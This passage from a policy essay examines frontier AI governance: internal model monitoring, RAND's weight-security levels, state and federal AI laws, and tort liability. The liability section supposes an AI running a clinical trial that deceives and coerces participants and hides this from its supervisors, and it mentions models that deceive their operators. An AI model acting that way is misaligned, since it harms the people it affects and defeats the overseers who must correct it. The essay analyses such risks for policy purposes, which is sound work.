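| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (proposed) | None that officials could enforce through the ban on deployment | Code, data and weights on request | Department of Energy |

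### What companies have adopted themselves

An earlier LessWrong post, *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, complained that companies used unreleased models to write security-critical code and analyze safety tests, largely without monitoring them. Practice has since changed, at least at OpenAI. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and release. OpenAI tests whether the models its staff use behave as intended and closely monitors what they do.

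In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. This requirement would take effect earlier in development than any of the duties in the state laws. OpenAI said it was still working toward full safety cases.

Outside scrutiny has advanced more slowly. Sam Altman said he would give outside researchers "employee level" access to evaluate safety, but the pilot program appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

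Whether these commitments are legally binding depends partly on where the company puts them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* deals with legal requirements, while its separate Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach and can go beyond the law. A promise in the Frontier Governance Framework is therefore probably enforceable under the state laws, but OpenAI could abandon one that appears only in a blog post without breaking those laws. The status of promises in the Preparedness Framework is less clear. OpenAI writes that the two documents together describe its practices, so a prosecutor could argue that the state laws cover both.

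A drafter could remove the doubt by requiring the legal framework to include every public safety commitment a company has made about internal use. This might discourage companies from making such commitments, so the law would also need a minimum standard. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as relying on companies to design their own practices while officials verify their claims. They also list AI that fully automates AI research among the problems California has not yet addressed.

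### Trade secrets, cost and slower research

Internal models reveal more about a company's plans than its products do. A report on how a model speeds up research could show competitors which methods work, and a state office that stores such reports could become a target for spies. Kwon and Casper reply that regulators of banks, nuclear plants and medicines already handle valuable secrets. Doing the same for AI would take secure facilities and expert staff, which a small state agency may not have. Until it has them, officials could inspect the most sensitive material on the company's premises, as Illinois's auditors may have to. Officials need to know what a model can do and how the company controls it, but they seldom need to know how the company trained it.

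Cost is a weaker objection to requiring reports than to requiring monitoring, because large developers can easily afford to write four summaries a year. Monitoring is expensive. OpenAI's new system has a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A law requiring monitoring for every internal model would be hard to justify, but requiring it for models with access to critical systems would be more reasonable. Companies could extend some of the precautions they already take for public models, though Kwon and Casper argue that they could extend most of them. A filter that blocks dangerous requests would defeat the purpose of a helpful-only model, so such models need other precautions, including tight limits on who can use them.

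The most serious objection is that the rules could slow useful research, including research on safety. Scientists who study deception sometimes build deceptive models, and having to assess every experiment could stop them from trying new ideas. An exemption for small experiments would prevent much of this delay, as long as it ended when the company began to rely on the model's work. Developers would still face some delay that their competitors in countries without such rules would not.

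## Security standards for model weights

Rules about how a company may test, use or release a model bind only that company. Someone who steals the weights can ignore them, so any law on frontier AI depends on how well developers protect the weights. No general American law sets a minimum level of protection for model weights. California requires large developers to write a security plan and follow it, and New York and Illinois will soon do the same. The EU AI Act requires "adequate" protection but doesn't define it.

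### What a thief gains

Training is the expensive part of making a model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the most detailed study of weight security, by the research organization RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running a finished model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that rate, someone who had stolen GPT-4 could have generated more than 15 trillion tokens for $78 million. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but RAND thinks the weights might reveal it.

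A stolen copy of a model runs without the developer's account bans and output filters. Other safeguards are often built into the weights, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out, and a thief can try to remove those by fine-tuning. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, stolen weights pose risks similar to those of weights that developers publish on purpose. But closed models are more capable on average, and a thief has no reputation or business to protect by limiting how the model is used.

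A company cannot cancel stolen weights the way it can replace a stolen password. The thief can copy the file to any number of machines, where the developer cannot find, change or disable it. Even if police arrested the thief, they might not know whether they had recovered every copy.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND counts one or arguably two leaks of leading models, Meta's LLaMa and a model from Mistral, but people who had received the weights legitimately appear to have leaked them. The absence of known thefts is only weak evidence of good security. National security experts told RAND that the public never hears about the vast majority of attacks by well-resourced states, and such intruders often go unnoticed for years.

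Securing a model's weights does not prevent other ways of copying its abilities. In September 2026, three US security agencies warned that Chinese companies were using distillation, training their own models on the answers of American frontier models (Townsend, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, 2026). RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that an employee can also give away some research methods in a brief conversation. Weights are easier to protect than this kind of know-how because they are a huge file that few people ever need to read in full.

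### RAND's five security levels

RAND's team interviewed about 30 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. The team listed 38 ways of stealing weights, estimated which of five classes of attacker could carry out each one, and worked out the protection needed against each class. The resulting scale runs from SL1 to SL5, and each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

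| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, regular software updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, corporate spies, disgruntled employees | Very limited access, software that lets staff use weights without copying them, two independent layers of security |
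| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage cut off from outside networks, protection equivalent to that for top secret information, eight independent layers |

SL4 and SL5 differ in how much effort the attacker makes. A leading state can run more than 100 standard operations a year but gives top priority to only a handful.

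From SL4 upward, RAND's standards do not rely on software or ordinary hardware at the most critical points. One measure is a hardware limit on outgoing data. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes. If the machines holding it can send out only 1 megabyte per second, copying the file takes 2 million seconds, or about 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice. The same connection could still carry roughly 250,000 tokens of ordinary text per second, though a very popular service might need more. RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether such limits work without harming legitimate use.

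Experts agreed closely about security levels 1 and 2 (SL1 and SL2) but much less about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

A company cannot make up for a security gap in one place by spending more in another. It might encrypt its main storage perfectly and still have the model's weights stolen because a researcher left a second copy on a poorly protected machine.

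### How well companies protect their weights now

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. People familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both below SL3.

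Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair reason to doubt the exact grade, but Anthropic largely concedes the main point. In an August risk report, it described sophisticated insiders and state attackers using previously unknown software flaws as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and said no frontier developer could defend against them. The remaining dispute is mostly about how well the companies can stop criminals and ordinary insiders.

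*Closing the AI Security Gap* similarly puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. But in May 2025, the co-leader of a group working on SL5 said in a talk, *Security*, that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops. RAND's benchmark prohibits this at SL2 and above, so a company could have had many SL3 measures in place and still failed a basic SL2 requirement.

Recent breaches have involved access to models or company systems. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that contractors had exploited a flaw to use its Mythos Preview model outside their assigned work. The route had been open for several weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it, which was possible only because the contractors never had the weights.

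CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes how researchers from a small Indian security firm broke into OpenAI with the help of Claude. RAND's scale assumes that weaker attackers lack certain abilities, but AI may be giving them some of these, so a defense that stopped criminals in 2024 might not stop them in 2027.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, proposes a national effort to reach SL5. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of more than 50 participants, including AI companies, chip providers and national security leaders, that is writing a technical standard. The group has begun with the slowest parts, such as building facilities and buying hardware, to keep SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. Lawmakers therefore can't yet cite a complete standard for the highest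 level.

### Describe, follow your own plan, or meet a standard

Suppose a company keeps a copy of its weights on a researcher's laptop. If the law only requires the company to describe its security, it can comply by reporting the copy. If the law requires the company to follow its own security plan, it breaks the law only if the plan promised to keep weights off laptops. If the law sets an external standard that bans such copies, the company breaks the law regardless of what its plan says.

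In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for unreleased model weights. They also agreed to give access only to employees who needed it for their jobs. No law required the companies to keep these commitments. Biden's executive order, issued that October, required developers of powerful AI models only to describe to the government how they protected their weights.

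SB 1047 would have set a loose external standard. Before training a covered model, a developer had to put in place "reasonable" administrative, technical and physical protections that were appropriate to the model's risks and took sophisticated attackers into account. A court would have had to decide what was reasonable. The company in the example would probably have lost, since even RAND's second level (SL2) forbids the laptop copy. The outcome of a case about SL4 measures would have been much harder to predict.

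The three state laws instead require a large frontier developer to follow its own plan. Its frontier AI framework must describe how it uses cybersecurity practices to protect unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or transfer, by insiders as well as outsiders. A developer could promise only "industry-standard measures", a promise that would be almost impossible to break. It would also have a legitimate reason to be vague, because it must publish the framework, and a detailed account of its defenses would help attackers. A confidential annex would let it give the regulator those details without publishing them.

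"Unreleased" most naturally describes weights that the developer has not published, including those behind a public chatbot, but a company could argue that it released the model when it launched the chatbot.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. This is an external standard, but the article does not specify which attackers providers must be able to stop.

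Under the Code of Practice, signatories set a "security goal" that names the attackers they intend to stop. These must include insiders and outside attackers without state backing, along with any others the company should expect given its models' abilities. Signatories must then adopt protective measures, such as tracking every copy of the weights and encrypting them, or substitute others that achieve the same result. A March 2025 draft named RAND's SL3 as the minimum. The final version dropped that reference, which makes the duty more adaptable but also easier to dispute.

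The strongest American provision is in defense procurement. Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025 (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025), requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys. The framework must address the "unintended exposure or theft" of AI systems (quoted by Freshfields). The Pentagon must then add the framework to its procurement rules, so that contractors developing, storing or hosting AI for the department have to comply (Crowell & Moring, *CMMC for AI?*, 2026).

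This would be an external standard with a serious penalty, the loss of defense business, but a developer could avoid it by not selling to the Pentagon. It might also protect only the systems the Pentagon uses and leave out a more capable research model. A bill in the US Congress deals more directly with companies that supply frontier models to the Pentagon, and lists theft of weights among the incidents it covers.

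Section 6601 of the same act calls for National Security Agency guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states, as Lawfare notes. The guidance covers the right attackers, but developers do not have to follow it.

Executive Order 14409 sets no security standard for model weights, although the Congressional Research Service sees in it a continuing shift from AI safety to protecting AI against outside threats. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing regime. The order does mention cybersecurity and insider-risk protections, but in Alston & Bird's summary these are conditions on giving the government early access to a model. They would protect the model during the government's examination without requiring the developer to improve security on its own servers.

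The federal government came closer to a general rule in January 2025, when the Biden administration issued export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The controls set security conditions for storing these weights abroad in some cases. In May, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the controls.

| Instrument | Kind of duty | Can anyone enforce it? |
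|---|---|---|
| July 2023 commitments | Follow a voluntary promise | No |
| The order | Describe | Yes, until its revocation, but only the duty to report |
| SB 1047 | Meet a general standard of reasonable protection | Never became law |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Follow your own plan | State attorney general |
| EU AI Act | Meet a general standard of adequate protection | European Commission |
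| Code of Practice | Set a goal above a minimum and meet it | Commission, through the act |
| Defense policy act, section 1513 | Meet the Pentagon's framework | Pentagon, through contracts |
| Executive Order 14409 | None | No |

### Should each developer set its own standard?

General cybersecurity frameworks have moved from fixed security levels toward letting each organization define its own needs. RAND considers this reasonable when an organization mainly risks its own money. A frontier developer also puts other people at risk. If someone uses stolen weights to attack a hospital, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the harm, so a company that considers only its own losses will spend too little on security.

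A company can also adjust its standard to fit the security it already has. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended its ASL-3 standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the threats it covers. Previously, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. Eight days after the amendment, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3, and described the model's security measures as protection against non-state threats. Anthropic may simply have corrected a promise it could not keep, which is better than leaving a false one in place. The state laws would allow the same kind of change.

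Fixed standards have the opposite problem, because they can be hard to change. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted in memory while a chip works on it. In mid-2024, RAND's experts considered it an important next step but not yet ready for routine use. A statute written then might have left it out, or required it before it was ready. RAND also expected its advice on AI-specific defenses to change quickly. By comparison, the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists versions from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4 in July 2026.

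A developer that can pay for a frontier training run can afford to keep weights off laptops and restrict access, but SL4 and SL5 slow down research. Some of RAND's experts thought a company could not secure its weights unless it cut the number of people with access to them to the low tens, while others found that unnecessary or impractical. A company that accepted such limits alone could fall behind its competitors, which is an argument for a rule that applies to all developers.

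An auditor can easily check some measures, such as where copies of the weights are kept, who can open them and whether one person can approve a transfer alone. It is much harder to check whether a system meets RAND's definition of SL3, which is that it can "likely thwart" criminal syndicates and insiders. Auditors could hire experts to attack the system, but a failed attack would prove only that those experts failed in the time they had. Standards that developers set for themselves are often even harder to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes Anthropic for offering a vague estimate of how much to spend on containment instead of a measurable threshold. Illinois's auditors will also have little to check when a developer's plan is vague.

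RAND's benchmarks refer to existing rules that auditors know how to use. According to *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), SL3 draws on NIST's SP 800-171 or an equivalent, and SL4 draws on the federal standards for high-impact systems. But RAND did not write the benchmarks as a complete standard or compliance regime, so lawmakers should not simply copy them into a statute.

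Proposals differ mainly on whether security standards should be voluntary. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes that NIST define three voluntary security levels based on RAND's work. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have the government set hazard levels, specify the safeguards for each, and place independent examiners inside the companies. OpenAI has asked governments to require both developers and the companies that host their models to secure their systems. Including hosts would close a gap in Biden's order.

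A good compromise would be a statute that names the attackers a developer must be able to stop, with a technical agency publishing the required measures and updating them every year. A developer could use a different measure if an auditor with full access agreed that it worked as well. SL3 would be a sensible starting point for the largest developers, with a deadline for SL4 that gives them time to rebuild their data centers. Requiring SL5 immediately would amount to a ban on frontier models if officials enforced it. Some SL5 measures need government help, so the law would also have to assign duties to the national security agencies.

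### Theft and open release are separate questions

Some developers publish their weights deliberately, and RAND notes that securing particular copies then has no value. A security rule leaves the decision to publish with the developer, so someone can favor protecting weights from theft without favoring limits on publication.

A thief is usually a single group that keeps the model secret and may be hostile. Publishing the weights makes the model available to everyone, including researchers who look for flaws, small companies that could not train a model themselves, and criminals. Whether the benefits of publication outweigh the harm depends on the model, and reasonable people disagree. Almost nobody argues against securing weights that a company has decided to keep private.

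Biden's order also treated the questions separately. In July 2024, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration released the report the order had commissioned on open weights. The agency considered how much risk open weights add beyond that of closed models and existing technology. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule out future ones, and recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act.

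The report was about deliberate publication, so that finding is not a reason to reject a security standard. The report is also more than two years old and covered much weaker models, so it does not settle whether a developer should publish a frontier model's weights today.

A carelessly worded duty to prevent "any unauthorized access to a model" could accidentally make it impossible to publish the weights, since the developer cannot control who uses a published copy. The state laws avoid this by referring to unreleased weights. The Code of Practice ends its security duties when the weights become publicly available for download, and exempts any model less capable than one that people can already download. This exemption means developers do not have to guard a model that would give a thief nothing new, but someone will have to decide which of two models is more capable. A model that is worse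 at mathematics might still be better at hacking, so the comparison should assess dangerous abilities separately.

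## Liability for harm caused by frontier models

Officials enforce nearly all the duties described so far, but under liability law the injured person can sue the developer for compensation.

Critics wrote that Biden's order imposed no liability, meaning that it added none to existing law. People could still sue a developer under state law, as they can today. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois add no right to sue for compensation. Revised EU rules go further and, from 9 December 2026, make companies liable for defective software without proof that they were careless.

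### Three ways to sue, and how a fine differs

Tort law deals with harm that one party does to another outside a contract. The injured party sues for compensatory damages, which *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes as money that restores the victim to their position before the harm. Tort law in the United States is mainly state law, so the rules vary by state.

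Someone harmed by a frontier model would ordinarily sue for negligence. They would have to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the harm. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis *SB 813* (2025) cites the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill".

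Product liability applies to companies that make or sell defective products. If one ladder in a thousand leaves the factory with a cracked rung, the maker has to pay for the resulting injuries, however good its inspections were. If the design itself is defective, American courts usually ask whether a safer design was feasible, which is close to the test for negligence.

Strict liability means the defendant pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. American courts apply it to "abnormally dangerous" activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of a neighbor who blasts with dynamite or keeps a pet tiger. The plaintiff still has to prove that the activity caused the injury.

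Suppose an AI agent that runs a chemical plant opens the wrong valve and burns someone living next door.

| Route | What the plaintiff must prove, besides causation and injury | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer did not take reasonable care | The neighbor |
| Product liability | The agent is a product and had a defect | The neighbor |
| Strict liability for a dangerous activity | The activity is abnormally dangerous | The neighbor |
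| Civil penalty | The state proves a violation of a statute; nobody need be hurt | The state |

Unlike damages, which grow with the harm, fines are usually capped by statute. If a model destroys $40 million of hospital equipment, California can collect at most $1 million for each violation of SB 53, and the hospital gets none of it. The hospital could recover all $40 million through a successful tort suit. But a suit for damages normally requires an injury, while the state can fine a developer for skipping a required step even if no one has been hurt yet.

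### Why critics thought existing law was too weak

The first difficulty is proving carelessness. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, the law professor Gabriel Weil's summary of a longer article, explains that a plaintiff would have to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. For a model that deceives its operators, there may be no such precaution, because nobody yet knows how to rule that behavior out. Not building the model would have prevented the injury, but under current law that does not count as a reasonable precaution. A developer that follows normal industry practice could therefore take a serious risk without being liable for the resulting harm.

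Causation can be just as hard to prove. If a poisoner consulted a chatbot, the victim's family has to show that the chatbot's answers made a difference, even though the poisoner might have found the same facts in a library. The developer holds the conversation logs, if it kept them, but there may be no logs at all if the poisoner ran a published model on a laptop.

Courts are also reluctant to make a company pay for someone else's deliberate crime, unless the company should have foreseen it. This defense is weaker for frontier developers than for most companies, because they publish documents about these crimes. A developer whose framework lists biological weapons among a model's main risks would find it hard to argue in court that nobody could have foreseen their use.

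There is also a long-standing dispute over whether software is a product. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) quotes one scholar's view that treating AI systems as products is "partially applicable at best" and that they are closer to services. If a court agrees, the plaintiff loses the advantages of product liability and has to prove negligence.

Finally, a developer cannot pay more in damages than its assets and insurance cover. A $50 billion accident would ruin a company with $50 billion in assets and insurance just as a $1 trillion accident would, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger one. After a severe enough catastrophe, there might be no working court to sue in.

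### Weil's proposal

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes solving the first problem with strict liability. Courts could treat training and deploying unpredictable AI systems as abnormally dangerous, or legislatures could require them to. Courts would then no longer have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field. Developers would also have a reason to look for new safety methods, since following established ones would not protect them from liability.

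It is unclear whether courts would agree. The doctrine covers uncommon activities, and using AI is now about as common as using a car, though only a few companies train frontier models. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) considers strict liability a viable option where nobody can identify fault, but adds that tort law has mostly not developed that way.

Weil would use punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation, to address harms too large to compensate. He would make a developer pay for the risk of a catastrophe when its system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been far worse, because nobody can collect damages after the catastrophe itself.

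In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial has trouble recruiting patients, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The drug makes 100 of the participants seriously ill, at a cost of $100,000 each.

- Compensatory damages: 100 × $100,000 = $10 million
- Risk of catastrophe, as the jury estimates it: a 0.2% chance of $1 trillion in harm
- Expected harm from that risk: 0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion
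- Punitive damages for each patient: $2 billion ÷ 100 = $20 million

In this simplified example, if only one in ten equally risky deployments led to an accident and a lawsuit, and each lawsuit ended in a $2 billion award, developers would pay an average of $200 million per deployment for a risk worth $2 billion. The award would have to be $20 billion to make up the difference, and an award that large could bankrupt many developers.

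Weil acknowledges that current law is an obstacle to his proposal. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and courts dislike awards many times larger than the compensation. The US Supreme Court suggested in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional, and the ratio in Weil's example is 200 to 1. He thinks state courts have the power to relax the malice requirement, but that legislation is the more likely route.

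A jury would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that did not happen. Raising its estimate from 0.1% to 0.4% would raise the punitive award from $1 billion to $4 billion. Weil replies that regulators have to estimate the same risk, and must do so before they have seen the system fail. That is true, but a regulator can often choose a precaution that makes sense at either figure, while the award is proportional to the estimate.

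### Innovation, insurance and open models

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in Lawfare that tort law should mainly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives, and worried that strict liability would hold back innovation. Weil replied that strict liability discourages only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, and that governments can subsidize useful projects.

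Combining strict liability with subsidies works better in theory than in practice. A developer whose model helps discover a medicine earns only part of the medicine's value to society, but under strict liability it would pay for all the harm the model caused. Some worthwhile projects would therefore lose money unless the subsidies happened to reach them. This is less of a problem when precautions cost little, because a developer could take them without giving up the project.

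Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance coverage that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. An insurer has its own money at stake, so it might refuse to cover a model that an overconfident chief executive wanted to release. But insurers set prices from past claims, and there are none for AI catastrophes. If no insurer offered a policy, and the company could not raise enough capital to insure itself, the requirement would in effect ban the model.

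*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes liability rules for AI modeled on those for nuclear power. Developers would be strictly liable for the gravest accidents, up to a limit, and nobody else could be sued for them. Limiting liability and confining it to developers would keep insurance premiums affordable. The paper argues that the limit would change less than it seems to, because bankruptcy already limits what a company pays.

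Weil rejects this model. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited the liability of American nuclear operators, which left the public to bear the largest losses. He argues that this is tolerable only where regulators know how to make the technology safe, as they do with reactors. The disagreement depends a good deal on where the limit is set. A limit near the total a developer could pay weakens deterrence very little, but the loss becomes large as the limit falls to a small fraction of the developer's assets.

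Strict liability would be hardest on developers who publish their models' weights, because they cannot monitor or withdraw the copies. *A risk-based approach to assessing liability risk for AI-driven harms* (2024) notes that strict liability normally requires the owner to have some ability to control the AI. Developers do, however, control whether to publish. Weil thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists built a bioweapon with a modified version of one of its open models. He does not think a court could hold Meta liable if its open model helped Chinese competitors catch up and OpenAI then rushed out a dangerous product in response. He suggests regulating open release directly to address such indirect effects.

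A legislature could limit the burden by applying strict liability to an open model only if it was more dangerous than the models people could already download. Universities and small companies would then rarely have to worry about strict liability.

Weil's approach also depends on small accidents happening before large ones. A developer that expects no smaller accident before a catastrophe would not fear punitive damages. A developer might also prevent the small accidents it would have to pay for without reducing the chance of a catastrophe. Liability also cannot make a company able to keep out a foreign intelligence service, so Weil accepts that frontier models may need some security regulation as well.

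### What SB 1047 offered and the state laws left out

SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm. California's Attorney General could have sued violators for penalties and damages, including punitive damages under the usual malice standard. The bill would also have voided contract terms that shifted this liability to customers, and required courts to disregard a corporate structure that a developer had set up to avoid liability.

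Injured people could not have sued under SB 1047, but its duty of care would have helped them in an ordinary negligence suit, because they could have cited a statute that required developers to guard against the harm they had suffered.

The final text of California's SB 53 has no general duty of care and no provision for damages. The headline of San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line* reports that the law trades away liability provisions. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 expressly rule out private suits brought under them.

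A ban on private suits under a statute usually does not bar ordinary tort claims. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test for biological misuse, skips the test, and someone uses the model to make a toxin. The victims could not sue for a violation of the RAISE Act, but they could sue for negligence and present the broken promise to the jury as evidence. The developer would object that breaking its own plan does not prove a lack of reasonable care, especially if the plan was stricter than its competitors'. A drafter who wants such evidence to count should say so in the statute and make clear that the ban covers only claims under that statute.

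### Voluntary audits in court under California's SB 813

Legislators have proposed several bills to protect developers from lawsuits, including an early version of California's SB 813. As amended in March 2025, the bill would have let private organizations approved by the Attorney General certify AI models. Certification would have been a complete defense in injury lawsuits, except against claims of intentional misconduct.

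The California Senate Judiciary Committee called this an "immunity shield" and warned that immunity removes a company's incentive to be careful. The committee also noted in its analysis that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifying organizations. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which rarely agree about lawsuits, both opposed the bill.

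Legislators then weakened the protection. The next version required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. The version that became law on 9 September 2026, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit done to a recognized standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a case, so a jury can weigh it along with the other evidence.

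The audits are voluntary. A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for the independent verification organizations that conduct them. The software industry group BSA welcomed amendments in August that removed a planned state commission and the state's task of writing safety standards. *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) describes a companion measure that sets up a state registry of AI auditors.

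SB 813 could help either side in court. It makes the fact of an audit relevant but doesn't mention passing it, so a developer could cite an audit as evidence of care, and the plaintiff could cite the auditor's criticisms. Some developers may avoid audits for that reason. The law also defines the audit as a check of the internal controls needed to comply with state law, which differs from testing whether the model is safe. A judge should explain that difference to the jury.

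### Shields and new rights to sue

Illinois considered a broader liability shield in 2026. SB 3444 would have protected frontier developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did $1 billion in damage, if the developers had published safety reports and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. The bill would have removed negligence claims for the worst harms, where victims most need compensation, in return for reports that SB 315 now requires anyway.

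The main proposal in Congress to expand liability is the *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and give plaintiffs four grounds for suing a developer: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, and a defect that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. On the last ground, the developer would be liable even if it "exercised all possible care".

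The bill addresses several of the problems with existing law. Its definition of design includes unexpected skills and behaviors, even if the developer never meant to create them. A court may infer a defect from the circumstances if defects ordinarily cause that kind of accident. Developers cannot use their terms of service to waive liability. If a developer is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the plaintiff can recover from the company that deployed the system.

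Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) points out that calling AI a product would also block developers from claiming Section 230 immunity, which protects online platforms from suits over what their users post. The law firm expects that a defect "at the time of sale" will be hard to prove in a system that keeps learning. It also questions whether it is fair to apply the bill to harm that occurred before the bill passed.

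Liability for open models would depend largely on the bill's exception for a "substantial modification" that the developer did not authorize or reasonably anticipate. Developers who publish weights today can reasonably anticipate that users will remove the safeguards, so the exception might protect them less than they hope.

Most of the bill's grounds for liability resemble rules that already apply to makers of cars and medicines, though Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) opposes it as a setback for American AI and the economy. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the bill would override state law only where the two conflict, so states could probably keep stronger protections.

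A bipartisan Senate draft bill might be less generous to plaintiffs. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the draft would create a duty of care for AI companies and override state AI laws. If the bill let only officials enforce that duty and also overrode state tort law, injured people would have fewer rights than they have now. Any federal bill should specify whether it preserves ordinary tort claims.

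### Europe's two directives

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a relevant duty of care, courts would sometimes have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

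The revised Product Liability Directive did become law, and it applies to products placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Claimants must prove a defect, damage and causation, but not negligence. If the technology makes a defect or causation excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the claimant has shown that it is likely. The manufacturer owes the same compensation even if a criminal helped cause the harm.

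The revised directive has large gaps for frontier AI. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss of data they do not use professionally. A company that loses business because of a faulty model cannot claim under it, although the withdrawn directive would have covered companies too. The revised directive also excludes free and open-source software unless someone supplies it commercially.

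Manufacturers can also argue that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may restrict this defense. The defense could matter a great deal for frontier models, whose developers often discover new behavior after release.

| Law or bill | Can an injured person sue under it? | Must they prove carelessness? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | No, but the Attorney General could have sought damages | Not applicable |
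| California SB 53 | No | Not applicable |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | No, the acts rule it out | Not applicable |
| California SB 813 | No, it affects evidence in other suits | Depends on the claim |
| AI LEAD Act (proposed) | Yes, if an individual | Not for an unreasonably dangerous defect |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Yes, if an individual | No |

### The chatbot suits

American courts have begun to apply existing law to AI in lawsuits brought by families whose children died. The most important early ruling came in Florida, where Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company that offers chatbots with invented personalities, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

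She also let Garcia pursue claims against Google as the alleged maker of a component, the underlying language model. This part of the ruling is the most relevant to frontier developers, because their models often reach the public inside other companies' products.

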